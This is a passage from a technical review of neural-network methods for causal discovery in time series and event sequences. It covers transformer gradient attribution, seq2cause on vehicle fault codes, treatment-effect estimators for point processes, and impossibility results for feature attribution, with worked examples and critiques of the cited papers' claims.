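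Finally, they count only the k highest-scoring inputs for each target as links. In the simulations, k was three, the average number of parents they had set in the simulator. This gives the transformer information that a user with real data would not have.

### The simulations

Wang and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on 50,000 to one million time points of simulated data. They ran each method with three random seeds and scored the recovered graphs against the true ones with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that the method reports). A perfect graph scores 1, and random guessing scored about 0.05 in the simplest setting.

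The table includes three standard competitors. PCMCI tests for conditional independence, here using linear correlations; DYNOTEARS fits a linear network by optimisation; and VAR-LiNGAM fits linear equations and relies on the noise being non-Gaussian. "Regimes" are stretches of the record with different causal graphs.

| Simulated system | Transformer | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
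| Linear, 10 series | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Linear, lags of up to 50 steps | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Neural-network equations, additive noise | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Neural-network equations, non-additive noise | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Two linear regimes, one million points | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
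| Ten linear regimes, one million points | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

On ordinary linear data, the transformer did about as well as the best linear methods, which are much simpler. Its lead is clearest with many nonlinear series and with changing regimes. Some of the methods it was compared with there assume linearity, but two nonlinear competitors, TCDF and NTS-NOTEARS, scored no better than 0.18 in any of the three nonlinear rows.

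Some of the gap comes from how many links each method kept. With 100 linear series, PCMCI found every true link, but only one in ten of the links it reported was real. The transformer could not report that many false links because the top-three rule fixed the size of its graph. With ten series, the rule kept 30 links and there were about 27 true links in total, so the transformer's precision of 0.91 was the highest the rule allowed.

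In the nonlinear rows, the transformer reached an F1 of only about 0.6, even though these simulated systems have no hidden variables or same-time effects. The theorem describes the true density, and a finite network may still be far from it. More data usually helped. With two linear regimes, for example, F1 rose from 0.62 at 50,000 points to 0.79 at one million. When Wang and colleagues added hidden variables, the transformer produced more false links.

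Attention weights were a poor substitute for gradients. They revealed little of the true graph in four-layer transformers but were much more accurate in one-layer transformers, where they also agreed better with LRP. Each layer mixes information from many inputs, so a high weight in a later layer does not correspond to a single past value.

The theorem also applies to any model that fits the conditional density, whether or not it is a transformer. A convolutional network did about as well as the transformer in many of the simulations. On CausalTime, a benchmark with air-quality, traffic and medical data, Wang and colleagues reported AUC, which does not require a choice of k. A small transformer with an added penalty on its gradients scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72 on the three datasets. A simple two-layer network scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87, and the Jacobian method from the previous section scored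 0.93, 0.73 and 0.75.

They also tried Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many other time series. Without further training, it forecast linear test data well but not perfectly, and the graph from its gradients was less accurate. Fine-tuning it on the data being analyzed improved both the forecasts and the graph. The model also could not tell one series from another, and giving each series a random label helped it recover the graph. A model can therefore produce useful forecasts well before its gradients reliably identify the graph.

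### How seq2cause works

Theorem 1 relies on derivatives, which have no obvious meaning for event types because nothing lies halfway between two fault codes. Math, who works at the carmaker BMW, compares probabilities instead. The data are sequences of events from a large vocabulary of types, and the predictor is a network trained like a language model to give the probability of each possible next event. A second network built on top of the first predicts outcomes such as vehicle failure. Neither network is trained further for the causal analysis.

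The test asks how much an event E reduces uncertainty about a target T, given the earlier history. T is a yes-or-no variable: whether a certain event comes next, or whether a certain outcome occurs. The measure is conditional mutual information:

I(T; E | history) = H(T | history) − H(T | E, history)

Here H(·) is entropy, the average uncertainty, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Suppose that a fault code appears half the time, and that the probability of a failure is 0.9 with the code and 0.1 without it. Before anyone checks for the code, the probability of a failure is 0.5, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. Knowing whether the code appeared reduces this to 0.33, so the information is about 0.37 nats. If a failure were equally likely with and without the code, the information would be zero.

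Seq2cause estimates both entropies by querying the frozen network with and without the event and averages the result over many histories that the network generates. It reports a link when the information exceeds a threshold.

When events are further apart, one could affect the other through the events in between. Seq2cause replaces those intermediate events with randomly drawn event types and averages over a few draws, so any remaining dependence should be a direct effect. This randomisation changes only the network's input, not what happens in a vehicle. Random sequences of fault codes may also differ from anything in the training data, and a low loss on real sequences does not guarantee good predictions on the random ones.

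Math combines many sequences into one graph of event types by adding up how much each candidate link improves the log probability of the observed events. A link stays in the graph if its total exceeds a fixed penalty for a larger graph plus an allowance for the network's errors.

### The error bound

Math's main theoretical claim is that better prediction brings more accurate causal discovery. It measures prediction by excess cross-entropy, ε. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, the average negative log of the probability the network assigned to what happened. Even a perfect model has some loss, because events are partly random, and ε is the network's loss above that minimum.

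Let δ = √(ε/2). By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the network's probabilities for any set of next events are then within δ of the true ones. A second inequality limits how far two entropies can differ when the distributions are that close:

Φ(δ) = δ ln 2 + (1 + δ) h(δ/(1 + δ))

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability q. The test subtracts one entropy from another, so the error in the estimated information, with enough sampled histories, is at most 2Φ(δ). It shrinks to zero as the network approaches the true distribution.

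To infer causes from information, Math assumes that causes precede their effects and that the record contains every causally relevant variable. The second assumption, called causal sufficiency, is stricter than conditional exogeneity. Math also assumes that outcomes do not affect events or one another, and that every true link carries more than twice as much information as the error bound, a condition called strong faithfulness.

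The bound is correct in the limit but very loose at realistic losses. The main simulations use ε = 0.05, which makes 2Φ(δ) about 1.14 nats. Information about a yes-or-no target cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so the bound rules out no possible value.

Math's sharper version counts only the part of the error that affects the target. If 0.05 nats of error were spread evenly over 1,000 event types, each would have an error of 0.00005 nats, and the formula would give a bound of about 0.07 nats (Math states 0.053). But an event with a probability of one in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.008 nats, which limits the average information about it, so strong faithfulness would require more information than is possible. The simulations instead used a threshold of 0.00003 nats, far below either bound. Their results are evidence that the method can work, but the theorem does not explain why it worked at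 these losses.

ε is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the minimum possible loss outside a simulation. Math suggests using the lowest validation loss that training reaches. The best available network then has a measured excess of zero, even if it has missed a pattern that a better network would learn.

### Simulated events and vehicle logs

Math first tested seq2cause on artificial sequences in which each event raised or lowered the probabilities of later ones, partly through nonlinear combinations. With 1,000 event types and sequences of 64 events, it recovered the links in single sequences with an F1 of 0.91. The other methods used:

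| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Change in the predicted probability ("Neural Granger") | 0.69 |
| Gradient-based attribution | 0.67 |
| Shapley values | 0.60 |
| Attention weights | 0.50 |

The first three of these methods used the same kind of network as seq2cause, but the definition of a true link may have favoured seq2cause. Math randomised an event in the simulator and counted a link if the distribution of the later event changed enough, using a measure closely related to the one in seq2cause. This is a fair test of whether the network reproduces the simulator's response to an intervention, but a less fair way to rank the methods, because an attribution score measures something else.

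In a separate test, F1 stayed at about 0.81 as the vocabulary grew from 100 to 8,000 types. seq2cause recovered the links well as long as the excess loss was below roughly 0.1. With worse networks, it missed more links but reported few false ones. Combining 50,000 sequences into a single graph was harder, with an F1 of 0.65. Without the allowance for network errors, small errors accumulated until the graph contained nearly every possible link, and only 4 per cent of its links were real.

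The real data consist of diagnostic trouble codes, which a vehicle's control units record when they detect a fault. The dataset had 300,000 sequences of about 150 events each, with 29,100 types of code and 474 outcomes. The networks came from an earlier paper on predicting failures, *Harnessing Event Sensory Data for Error Pattern Prediction in Vehicles* (Math, Lienhart and Schön, 2024). Math evaluated seq2cause on 50,000 of the sequences, looking for the codes that directly caused each outcome.

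| Task on the vehicle logs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2cause, causes in a single sequence | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| seq2cause, causes across all sequences | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| TF-IDF word-association score, across all sequences | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Five established algorithms for finding direct causes did not finish within three days. They finished on a reduced set of 500 codes and 5,000 sequences, but none exceeded an F1 of 0.024, compared with 0.60 for seq2cause. The scale is an achievement, but the evaluation on the logs did not include attribution methods, which were the stronger competitors in the simulations.

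The scores measure agreement with the causes that domain experts annotated for each outcome. Some of these annotations were partial, so seq2cause may have lost points for correct answers. The outcomes are "error patterns", which *Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning System for Error Pattern Rule Automation in Vehicles* (Math, Lorentz and colleagues, 2026) describes as Boolean combinations of trouble codes that experts write by hand. For example, a rule might assign an outcome when two codes are present and a third is absent. *Neuro-Symbolic Rule Discovery* describes the same kind of rules for a dataset of 29,100 codes.

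In that case the codes determine the outcome by definition. Finding them among 29,100 candidates is useful to a manufacturer that wants to automate rule writing, and causal sufficiency is easy to accept because the rule refers only to codes. Causal sufficiency is harder to accept for the physical failure, because a worn part may both trigger several codes and stop the car, and the part's condition is not in the log. Deleting a code would change the label without repairing the car. Agreement with the experts therefore does not test what would happen if a mechanic replaced a component.

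### One predictor, three systems

In both theorems, the assumptions make it possible to draw conclusions about the system from the data distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee comes from the structural model and that predictive dependence follows from it. Better training can make a network match the data distribution more closely, but it does not change whether the assumptions about the system are true.

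A small example shows why. At each time step a fresh, unrecorded shock W enters the system, and

X(t−1) = W + e
Y(t) = aX(t−1) + bW + noise

The shocks W and e are Gaussian with variance 1. Half of the variance of X comes from W, so the best guess of W from X alone is X/2. If a is the effect of X on Y and b is the effect of the hidden shock W on Y, the best forecast of Y(t) is therefore (a + b/2) X(t−1).

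| Effect of X on Y (a) | Effect of W on Y (b) | Noise variance | Best forecast of Y(t) | Forecast error variance | Conditional exogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 X(t−1) | 3 | Holds |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 X(t−1) | 3 | Fails |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 X(t−1) | 3 | Holds |

The three systems produce recorded data with exactly the same distribution. A perfect predictor is the same function in all three, with zero excess loss and a gradient of 0.5. No amount of data or training could distinguish the systems, yet raising X by 1 would raise Y by 0.5 in the first, have no effect on Y in the second, and lower Y by 0.5 in the third.

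Theorem 1 is consistent with all of them. In the second system, X is not a parent of Y but carries information about W, which violates conditional exogeneity, so the theorem does not apply. In the third system, the only past value related to W is X(t−1), which is a parent, so the assumption holds and the theorem correctly implies a link. Causal sufficiency, which Math requires, would rule out both the second and third systems.

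The second and third systems differ in whether X is a parent of Y, and conditional exogeneity depends on that difference. A user therefore cannot check the assumption from the data without already knowing part of the causal graph. The user has to justify it with other knowledge, such as how the system works or what the record leaves out. The assumption is most plausible for a simulator or an automated process that logs everything it uses.

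Math tested seq2cause on incomplete records by replacing events with random ones and, separately, by deleting events at random. Precision stayed above 0.8 when 40 per cent of the history was noise, and the method tolerated deletions of up to about 20 per cent. These tests resemble faulty logging, but a hidden common cause, such as a worn part, is missing from every sequence, including those used to train the network.

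The other assumptions can fail in ordinary data too. If a change in interest rates affects share prices within days, monthly records will show both changing in the same month. A predictor that uses only earlier months may then rely on last month's rates, because they help predict this month's rates. Wang and colleagues note that unmodelled same-time effects produce false links, much as hidden common causes do, and suggest passing the transformer's graph to a second algorithm that can handle same-time effects.

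### Existence and size

Even when every assumption holds, both methods are designed to establish whether a link exists, while a decision usually also requires the size and direction of the effect. In the first section's worked example, X has the same effect on Y at both noise levels, yet H = G/σ² is 1 when the noise variance is 1 and 0.11 when it is 9. H measures how clearly the link shows in the data, and squaring the gradient removes its sign.

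Without the division by σ², G does not depend on the noise. The practical score still differs from G because LRP multiplies the gradient by the input, so the score also reflects how large the input tends to be. Wang and colleagues also observed that the transformer assigned more attribution to the most recent time steps, even when the true parents were further back. Comparing scores across lags could therefore give the wrong timing for an effect.

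Conditional mutual information depends on how common the supposed cause is. If the fault code that raises the probability of a failure from 0.1 to 0.9 appears in 1 per cent of cases instead of half, the information falls from 0.37 to 0.017 nats, although the code makes the same difference whenever it appears. A code that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and appears half the time also gives 0.37 nats, so a cause of failures and a safeguard against them can have the same value.

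## Position three: causal influence means the effect of an intervention

The third position is concerned with the size and direction of an effect, which a list of Granger causes or a causal graph does not provide. Its supporters treat one event type as a treatment and another as an outcome, as in a medical trial, and estimate how much the first raises or lowers the rate of the second. *Causal Inference for Event Pairs in Multivariate Point Processes* (Gao, Subramanian and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for estimating this pairwise effect in event streams. The method determines whether event z amplifies, inhibits or does not affect event y after allowing for the other event types, and it does not require a graph of the whole system.

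### Treatment, outcome and covariates

A drug trial compares treated patients with untreated ones. An event stream may be a single long record, so Gao and colleagues compare moments in time. For each moment t they define:

- The treatment Z(t), which is 1 if z has occurred at least once in the last w time units and 0 otherwise. Repeated occurrences count once, and their timing within the window makes no difference.
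- The outcome λ_y(t), the conditional intensity of y. An intensity suits an outcome that can happen many times, unlike death in a medical trial.
- The covariates X(t), a list of yes-or-no answers to whether each other event type has occurred in the window. The past of y itself can be among them.

The average treatment effect is then

ATE = E[ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λ¹_y(t) − λ⁰_y(t)) dt ]

where λ¹_y(t) is the rate of y if z had occurred in the window, λ⁰_y(t) is the rate if it had not, T is the length of the record, and E averages over possible histories. An ATE of −0.1 per day means that a recent z lowers the rate of y by 0.1 events per day on average. The answer depends on w, because a tablet taken in the last hour and a tablet taken in the last week are different treatments. Gao and colleagues warn that a badly chosen window can bias the conclusion.

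They prove that the ATE is zero if z is not a direct cause of y. The intensity of y then depends only on the histories of other event types, so adding or removing z leaves it unchanged. (For the same reason, this ATE omits effects that pass through other events.)

An intervention can have a real effect even when its average treatment effect (ATE) is zero. In the earlier drug example, the drug lowered expected admissions by 0.1 in patients without a kidney condition and raised them by 0.3 in patients with it. If a quarter of patients have the condition, the ATE is 0.75 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0. Averaging can hide a real effect here, as it can in CAUSE.

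### Propensity scores and inverse weighting

At any moment either z has occurred recently or it has not, so the record never shows both rates. Simply comparing the two kinds of moment can mislead. Suppose that a patient takes anti-nausea tablets mostly during infections, and that infections also cause vomiting. A record of 1,000 days might look like this:

| | Days with a recent tablet | Vomiting rate | Days without | Vomiting rate |
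|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 160 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.5 |
| No infection | 80 | 0.1 | 720 | 0.2 |

The tablet lowers the rate by 0.1 in both rows. But the average rate is 0.30 on days with a tablet and 0.22 on days without, so the raw comparison makes the tablet look harmful.

Treatment studies correct for this with the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the covariates. For an event stream, Gao and colleagues compute it from durations:

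e(x) = P(Z = 1 | X = x) = (time with covariates x and a recent z) / (time with covariates x)

Here it is 160/200 = 0.8 during infections and 80/800 = 0.1 otherwise. Inverse weighting divides each treated moment by e and each untreated moment by 1 − e:

ATE = E[ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ ( Z(t) λ_y(t) / e − (1 − Z(t)) λ_y(t) / (1 − e) ) dt ]

Each tablet day without infection now counts as ten days, because only one in ten infection-free days had a tablet. After weighting, the 240 tablet days represent the full 1,000 days, with infections in their true proportion. Their weighted average rate is 0.16, compared with 0.26 for the days without a tablet. The difference, −0.10, is the true effect of the tablet.

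The correction needs two conditions, together called strong ignorability. First, given the covariates, whether z occurred must be unrelated to the two potential rates. This fails if an unrecorded event influences both z and y. Second, every combination of covariates must occur both with and without z (the overlap condition). If the patient took a tablet during every infection, the record would contain no data on infections without one.

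When overlap nearly fails, some weights become very large. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer stabilised weights, obtained by multiplying the treated weights by the overall share of treated time and the untreated weights by the overall share of untreated time.

The paper proves that the formula above is unbiased, but it gives a different procedure for use in practice. That procedure uses a fitted model to predict the rate at every moment with and without z, then multiplies both predictions by the same weight. If the predictions are correct, the weights are unnecessary, because the unweighted average of the differences is already the ATE. Worse, the unstabilised weights average 2, because treated and untreated time are each weighted to represent the whole record. In the tablet example, the procedure would therefore return −0.2, twice the true effect. Stabilised weights average 1, so with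 them it would return −0.1.

Weighting cannot correct predictions that ignore the covariates. Gao and colleagues describe a model in which the rate of y depends only on whether z has occurred. Applied to the tablets, this model would predict 0.30 and 0.22 at every moment. Because the difference is constant, weights that average 1 would leave it unchanged, and the conclusion would still be false. In their experiments, even the unweighted version gave different answers from a raw comparison, which suggests that the models they ran used more information than this. If so, the adjustment for confounding came mainly from the predictive model, not the weights.

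### Results on synthetic and medical data

Gao and colleagues first tested the method on data from three proximal graphical event models, in which the rate of each event type depends only on which other types have occurred in a recent window. They set the true window to 30 time units and drew the rates at random between 0.1 and 0.4. They compared the method with two simple scores. One was the raw difference in the rate of y with and without a recent z, and the other was the same difference averaged over combinations of other causes.

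They report that stabilised weighting had the smallest error throughout, sometimes a sixth of the simple scores' error. Its advantage over no weighting was less consistent. For the first model, with the window set to its true length, the root mean squared error was 1.84 for the raw difference, 0.57 with no weights, 0.59 with stabilised weights and 54.5 with unstabilised weights.

These errors are hard to reconcile with the set-up. If every rate lies between 0.1 and 0.4, no effect can exceed 0.3, so a method that always returned zero would have an error of at most 0.3. Gao and colleagues mention no rescaling that would explain the larger errors. If there was none, all the methods ranked in the experiment did worse than always returning zero.

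Overlap was also poor in these data. An event type that arrives at a rate of at least 0.1 has at most a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of being absent for 30 time units. Nearly all of the record therefore counted as treated, which helps to explain why the unstabilised weights performed so badly.

Estimation was easier on data from Hawkes processes, where an event type that nothing excites is absent from the window about 79 per cent of the time, given a base rate of 0.016 and a window of 15. Stabilised weighting generally had between a tenth and a third of the error of the simple scores.

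The real data covered meals, exercise, insulin doses and changes in blood glucose for 70 people with diabetes. An expert had listed 11 pairs in which one event makes another more likely. The table shows how many of the 11 each method placed among its highest-ranked pairs on held-out data.

| Method | Top 10 | Top 15 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised weighting | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Difference averaged over other causes | 4 | 5 | 6 |
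| Raw difference | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Weighting clearly improved on the raw difference, but weighting and the averaged difference never differed by more than one pair. The ranking used absolute values, so a method could score a hit while getting the direction of the effect wrong.

Several of the same researchers later used the kind of result this method produces as an input to a model. In *Pairwise Causality Guided Transformers for Event Sequences*, Shou, Bhattacharjya and colleagues give a transformer known causal pairs, such as "Z amplifies Y", to improve its predictions.

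### Effects that change under an outside intervention

A pairwise effect can vary. A meal raises blood glucose, but an insulin injection can counteract the rise. *Uncovering Causal Relation Shifts in Event Sequences under Out-of-Domain Interventions* (Zinat, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate effect for each state of such an intervention. Zinat, Zhou and colleagues start from the objection to CAUSE reported earlier, that better prediction is not pairwise causality, and criticize Gao and colleagues for assuming that causal relationships stay fixed.

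An "out-of-domain intervention" here is a recorded event that comes from outside the usual system. The researchers do not carry it out. Let c be 1 if the supposed cause has occurred in the recent window, and let v be 1 if the intervention has. The effect of the cause in intervention state v is

τ(v) = E[ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λ^(1,v)(t) − λ^(0,v)(t)) dt ]

where λ^(1,v) and λ^(0,v) are the outcome's rates with and without the cause in that state. A network that combines a transformer with a convolutional layer takes in the event history and a list of active interventions and estimates the rate. The method then weights that rate to obtain τ(v).

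In one simulated example of a shift, the outcome has a rate of 1.5, and the cause alone does not change it. When both the cause and the intervention are active, the rate rises to 5.5. The cause has an effect of 4 when the intervention is present and none when it is absent, so a single average would be wrong in both cases.

Zinat and colleagues state as a theorem that if c is a direct cause only when the intervention is present, then τ(1) is not zero and τ(0) is zero. They are right about τ(0), but τ(1) can also be zero because effects of opposite sign can cancel. This happens in the drug example when a quarter of the patients have the kidney condition.

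### An error in the control term

The weighting formula has a more serious problem. Zinat and colleagues define the propensity score as a joint probability, that the cause has occurred and the intervention is in state v:

e(v) = P(c = 1, intervention in state v | x)

The estimator correctly divides treated moments in state v by e(v), but it wrongly divides untreated moments by 1 − e(v). In an ordinary study, 1 − e is the probability of being untreated. Here, 1 − e(v) also includes all the time that the intervention spends in the other state. The correct divisor is P(c = 0, intervention in state v | x), which equals 1 − e(v) only if the intervention is always in state v.

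In the tablet example, suppose an unrelated intervention is active half the time and changes nothing. The true effect in either state is still −0.10. During infections, e(1) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Untreated moments with the intervention active make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of infection time, so the method should divide them by 0.1, but it divides by 0.6. Outside infections, it divides by 0.95 instead of 0.45. The untreated average shrinks from 0.26 to 0.09 while the treated average stays at 0.16, so the estimated effect is +0.07, and the helpful tablet appears harmful even though the record includes every confounder.

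The proof in the appendix covers the treated term, for which the division is correct, but omits the steps for the control term on the grounds that they are similar. The estimator as printed is still biased under the paper's assumptions. The formula for estimating the score from durations uses the same joint probability, so a notational error is less likely, but the code behind the experiments could have used the right divisor.

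### The simulations and the comparison with CAUSE

Zinat and colleagues simulated 1,000 sequences for each of three settings, averaging 500 events each. The sequences used 30 event types, with 20 serving as causes and covariates and 10 as outcomes. One setting had no outside interventions. In the "baseline" setting, 30 interventions altered the outcomes' base rates. In the "all impact" setting, 10 interventions altered base rates, 12 switched the influence of a cause on or off, and 8 did the same for a covariate.

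They compared their effect estimates with those of CAUSE in the two settings with interventions. Each cell in the table below gives their figure first and CAUSE's second. They call the average absolute error "bias".

| Setting | Intervention | Average absolute error | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Absent | 0.0155 / 0.0522 | 0.0141 / 0.00001 | 0.003 / 0.0046 |
| Baseline | Present | 0.1561 / 0.262 | 0.0002 / 0.0002 | 0.027 / 0.0708 |
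| All impact | Absent | 0.0209 / 0.0494 | 0.0027 / 0.00001 | 0.0038 / 0.0042 |
| All impact | Present | 0.1615 / 0.2192 | 0.0008 / 0.0002 | 0.0283 / 0.0498 |

When the intervention is present, their mean squared error is 62 per cent lower than that of CAUSE in the baseline setting and 43 per cent lower in the all-impact setting. The differences are small without the intervention.

If the true effect is fixed, the mean squared error in the first row cannot be 0.003 when the variance is 0.0141, because mean squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The numbers could be right if the true effect changed between repetitions, but a misplaced decimal point seems more likely, since a variance of 0.00141 would fit. The rows with the intervention present do not have this problem.

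In those rows, the variance of 0.0002 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.014, but the estimates miss by 0.156 on average. Nearly all of the error is therefore systematic, which is unexpected for an unbiased estimator. The faulty control term would produce this pattern if interventions were rarely active, because the wrong divisor would then differ most from the right one in the rows with the intervention present. A network that fits rare conditions badly would also produce it, so the cause cannot be determined from the table.

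It is also unclear what the CAUSE column measures. CAUSE produces intensities and Granger scores, neither of which are ATEs, and Zinat and colleagues do not explain how they derived an ATE. They describe CAUSE as a model that estimates the conditional intensity without accounting for the interventions. The most likely reading is that they put its fitted intensity into their own weighting formula in place of the transformer's. If so, they compared two ways of predicting event rates, without using integrated gradients.

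On that reading, CAUSE was at a disadvantage because only the transformer had the interventions as an input. But even in the setting without interventions, the root mean squared error of the predicted event times was 1.78 for the transformer and 3.89 for CAUSE, about the same gap as in the other settings. The architecture or the tuning must therefore account for much of the difference. A fairer test would give both networks the intervention events, compute an ATE from each with the same correct formula, and report the attribution scores separately.

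### Diabetes and machine maintenance

The real data provide no true effects to compare with. In the maintenance data, hourly sensor readings from 100 machines fall into 625 categories, each a possible cause. Scheduled replacements are the outside interventions, and failures that force an unscheduled replacement are the outcomes. Zinat and colleagues report only how well each model predicts, which does not test a causal effect. Their model's root mean squared error for event times was 419, against 3,501 for CAUSE, but CAUSE had a slightly better negative log-likelihood (289 against 301).

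For the diabetes data, from 70 patients, they report three findings and match each to medical literature:

- Glucose may fall after an insulin injection even when the patient has eaten more than usual.
- When a patient has symptoms of low blood sugar, a slow-acting insulin may lower glucose further.
- Physical activity strengthens the effect of insulin.

The directions are plausible, but the researchers had chosen the causes and interventions from established medical knowledge. They report no effect sizes that could be checked against the literature.

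The adjustment also leaves out earlier glucose readings, an obvious common cause that the data do contain. A patient with a high reading is more likely to inject insulin, and their glucose is also more likely to fall afterwards. In the analysis of insulin and activity, the only covariates are meals and symptoms of low blood sugar. Gao and colleagues allow the covariates to include the outcome's own past, whereas Zinat and colleagues treat outcomes and covariates as separate categories.

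Adding covariates makes propensity scores harder to estimate. With 19 yes-or-no covariates there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible combinations, while each simulated setting had about 500,000 events. Many combinations would appear rarely or never, which leaves little data for estimating a propensity score by counting durations. Zinat and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy falls as the number of covariates grows. The problem is worse with thousands of event types. Math notes that the expected number of times two given types occur together in one sequence shrinks roughly as the square of the ratio of sequence length to vocabulary size. For the vehicle logs, with 150 events and 29,100 codes, that is about 0.00003.

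### Position one's reply

Zhang and colleagues chose Granger causality knowingly, so CAUSE measures improved prediction by design. The complaint that it does so would be a fair criticism of someone who used the scores to decide on a treatment, but they do not propose that use.

They could add that the ATE estimators also work entirely from observed data. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zinat and colleagues intervened on any variable in a real system. A difference in rates can be treated as an intervention effect only by assuming that the record contains every confounder, which Zinat and colleagues call untestable. Anyone who accepts that assumption for an ATE should also accept it for a Granger analysis, and a Granger link then also indicates a direct cause, as in position two.

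Most of this literature relies on the same assumption. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) extends inverse weighting to a treatment that begins at a fixed moment in a time series, and assumes that the recorded history up to that moment accounts for who receives it. In *Graphical Criteria for the Identification of Marginal Causal Effects*, Røysland, Ryalen and colleagues (2022) define a more realistic intervention than Gao and colleagues do. The intervention changes the intensity of treatment, for instance by starting it earlier or giving radiotherapy more often, and they weight observed patient histories to resemble histories under the new policy. They provide graphical rules for checking which unrecorded processes can safely be ignored, but the user must supply the graph.

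Jiang, Chen and Ding (2023), in *An instrumental variable method for point processes*, address the case where some confounders are unmeasured. They warn that the parameters of a point process model then need not have a causal interpretation, so they use an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment.

Even if this reply is right, position three has the advantage that its estimates are easier to test. An ATE is defined by the two conditions it compares, a time window and a unit of measurement. A user can therefore say what it would mean for an estimate of −0.1 breakdowns per day to be wrong, and an experiment could check it. A CAUSE score of 0.15 is harder to test because its baseline is a history of untyped events, which no machine or patient could produce.

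### Deleting events from the history

The two positions are most similar when the process is known. Gao and colleagues then need no propensity scores. If z has occurred in the window, they delete every occurrence of it, leave the other events in place, and compute the new intensity of y. If z has not occurred, they insert one occurrence and compute the intensity the same way. The ATE is the difference between y's intensity with and without z, averaged over time. They obtained the true effects for their synthetic data this way.

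Applying the same steps to a trained neural point process instead of the known one amounts to ablation, or removing an input from a model and recording how the output changes. Anyone who has trained the network for CAUSE could do this without integrated gradients (IG). The two methods would give different results where inputs interact. For a patient with the kidney condition, deleting the drug changes the prediction by 0.3, while IG attributes 0.1 to the drug and the other 0.2 to the condition.

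Ablation gives the ATE only if the network has learned the true intensity and that intensity describes how the system responds to an intervention. The second condition holds in a simulation because the simulator uses the intensity to generate the events. From hospital or factory data, the network learns an intensity that summarises which events tend to follow which. Deleting a prescription from its input shows what the network predicts for patients whose records lack that prescription, and those patients may have gone without it because they were less ill.

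## Position four: attributions can misreport even the model

The first three positions disagree about what a trained network reveals about the data or the real system, but they mostly assume that attribution scores describe the network accurately. Critics of attribution think the dispute over causation is premature. If a network can depend on an input that gets a score of zero, the zero is poor evidence about Granger causality, let alone about the effect of an intervention.

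Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make the main theoretical case in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study questions about how a model responds to changed inputs, such as whether a higher credit score would improve a loan applicant's predicted outcome, or whether a network's diagnosis depends on a watermark in the X-ray. People already use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

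### What a complete and linear score leaves open

The theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if, as described earlier for IG, its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, which here may also be a distribution of inputs. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. IG and Shapley values have both properties.

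When a model has only one input, completeness alone determines that input's attribution score. In this example, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Each of the three models consists of straight lines through the points below, with the last line continuing past 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | IG | Change in output if the input rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
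| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | +0.1 |

A and B have the same score but respond to a small increase in opposite directions, while A and C respond identically but have scores of opposite sign. The score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1, so it carries no information about the slope at 1. Adding more inputs does not help, because a model may use only one of them, and linearity then reduces the problem to the case in the table.

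Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both. They assume that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the model class is rich enough to follow the chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood and two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and the scores do determine how a linear model behaves.

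### The user's test

To turn this into a claim about usefulness, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who must decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the input or that it falls. The user sees the scores and may apply any rule to them, including a random one. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. Their main theorem states that

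specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both sensitivity and specificity. The proof follows from the table. A and B have the same score, so the user rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability, h, for both. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − h, and sensitivity is at most h.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. Almost by definition, the gradient at the input always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. IG can fail even for such small changes, because it also depends on the model's behaviour far from the input, near the baseline. In CAUSE, the baselines are histories of untyped events, which never occur in training.

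The theorem concerns the worst case, but a trained network is not an arbitrary function, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 for between 25 and 50 per cent of these models. This is true if the baseline distribution has mean zero, but they omit that condition. With n = 2 and a fixed baseline of 0.8, which their statement allows, the signs would disagree for only about 2 per cent.

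### Tests on trained networks

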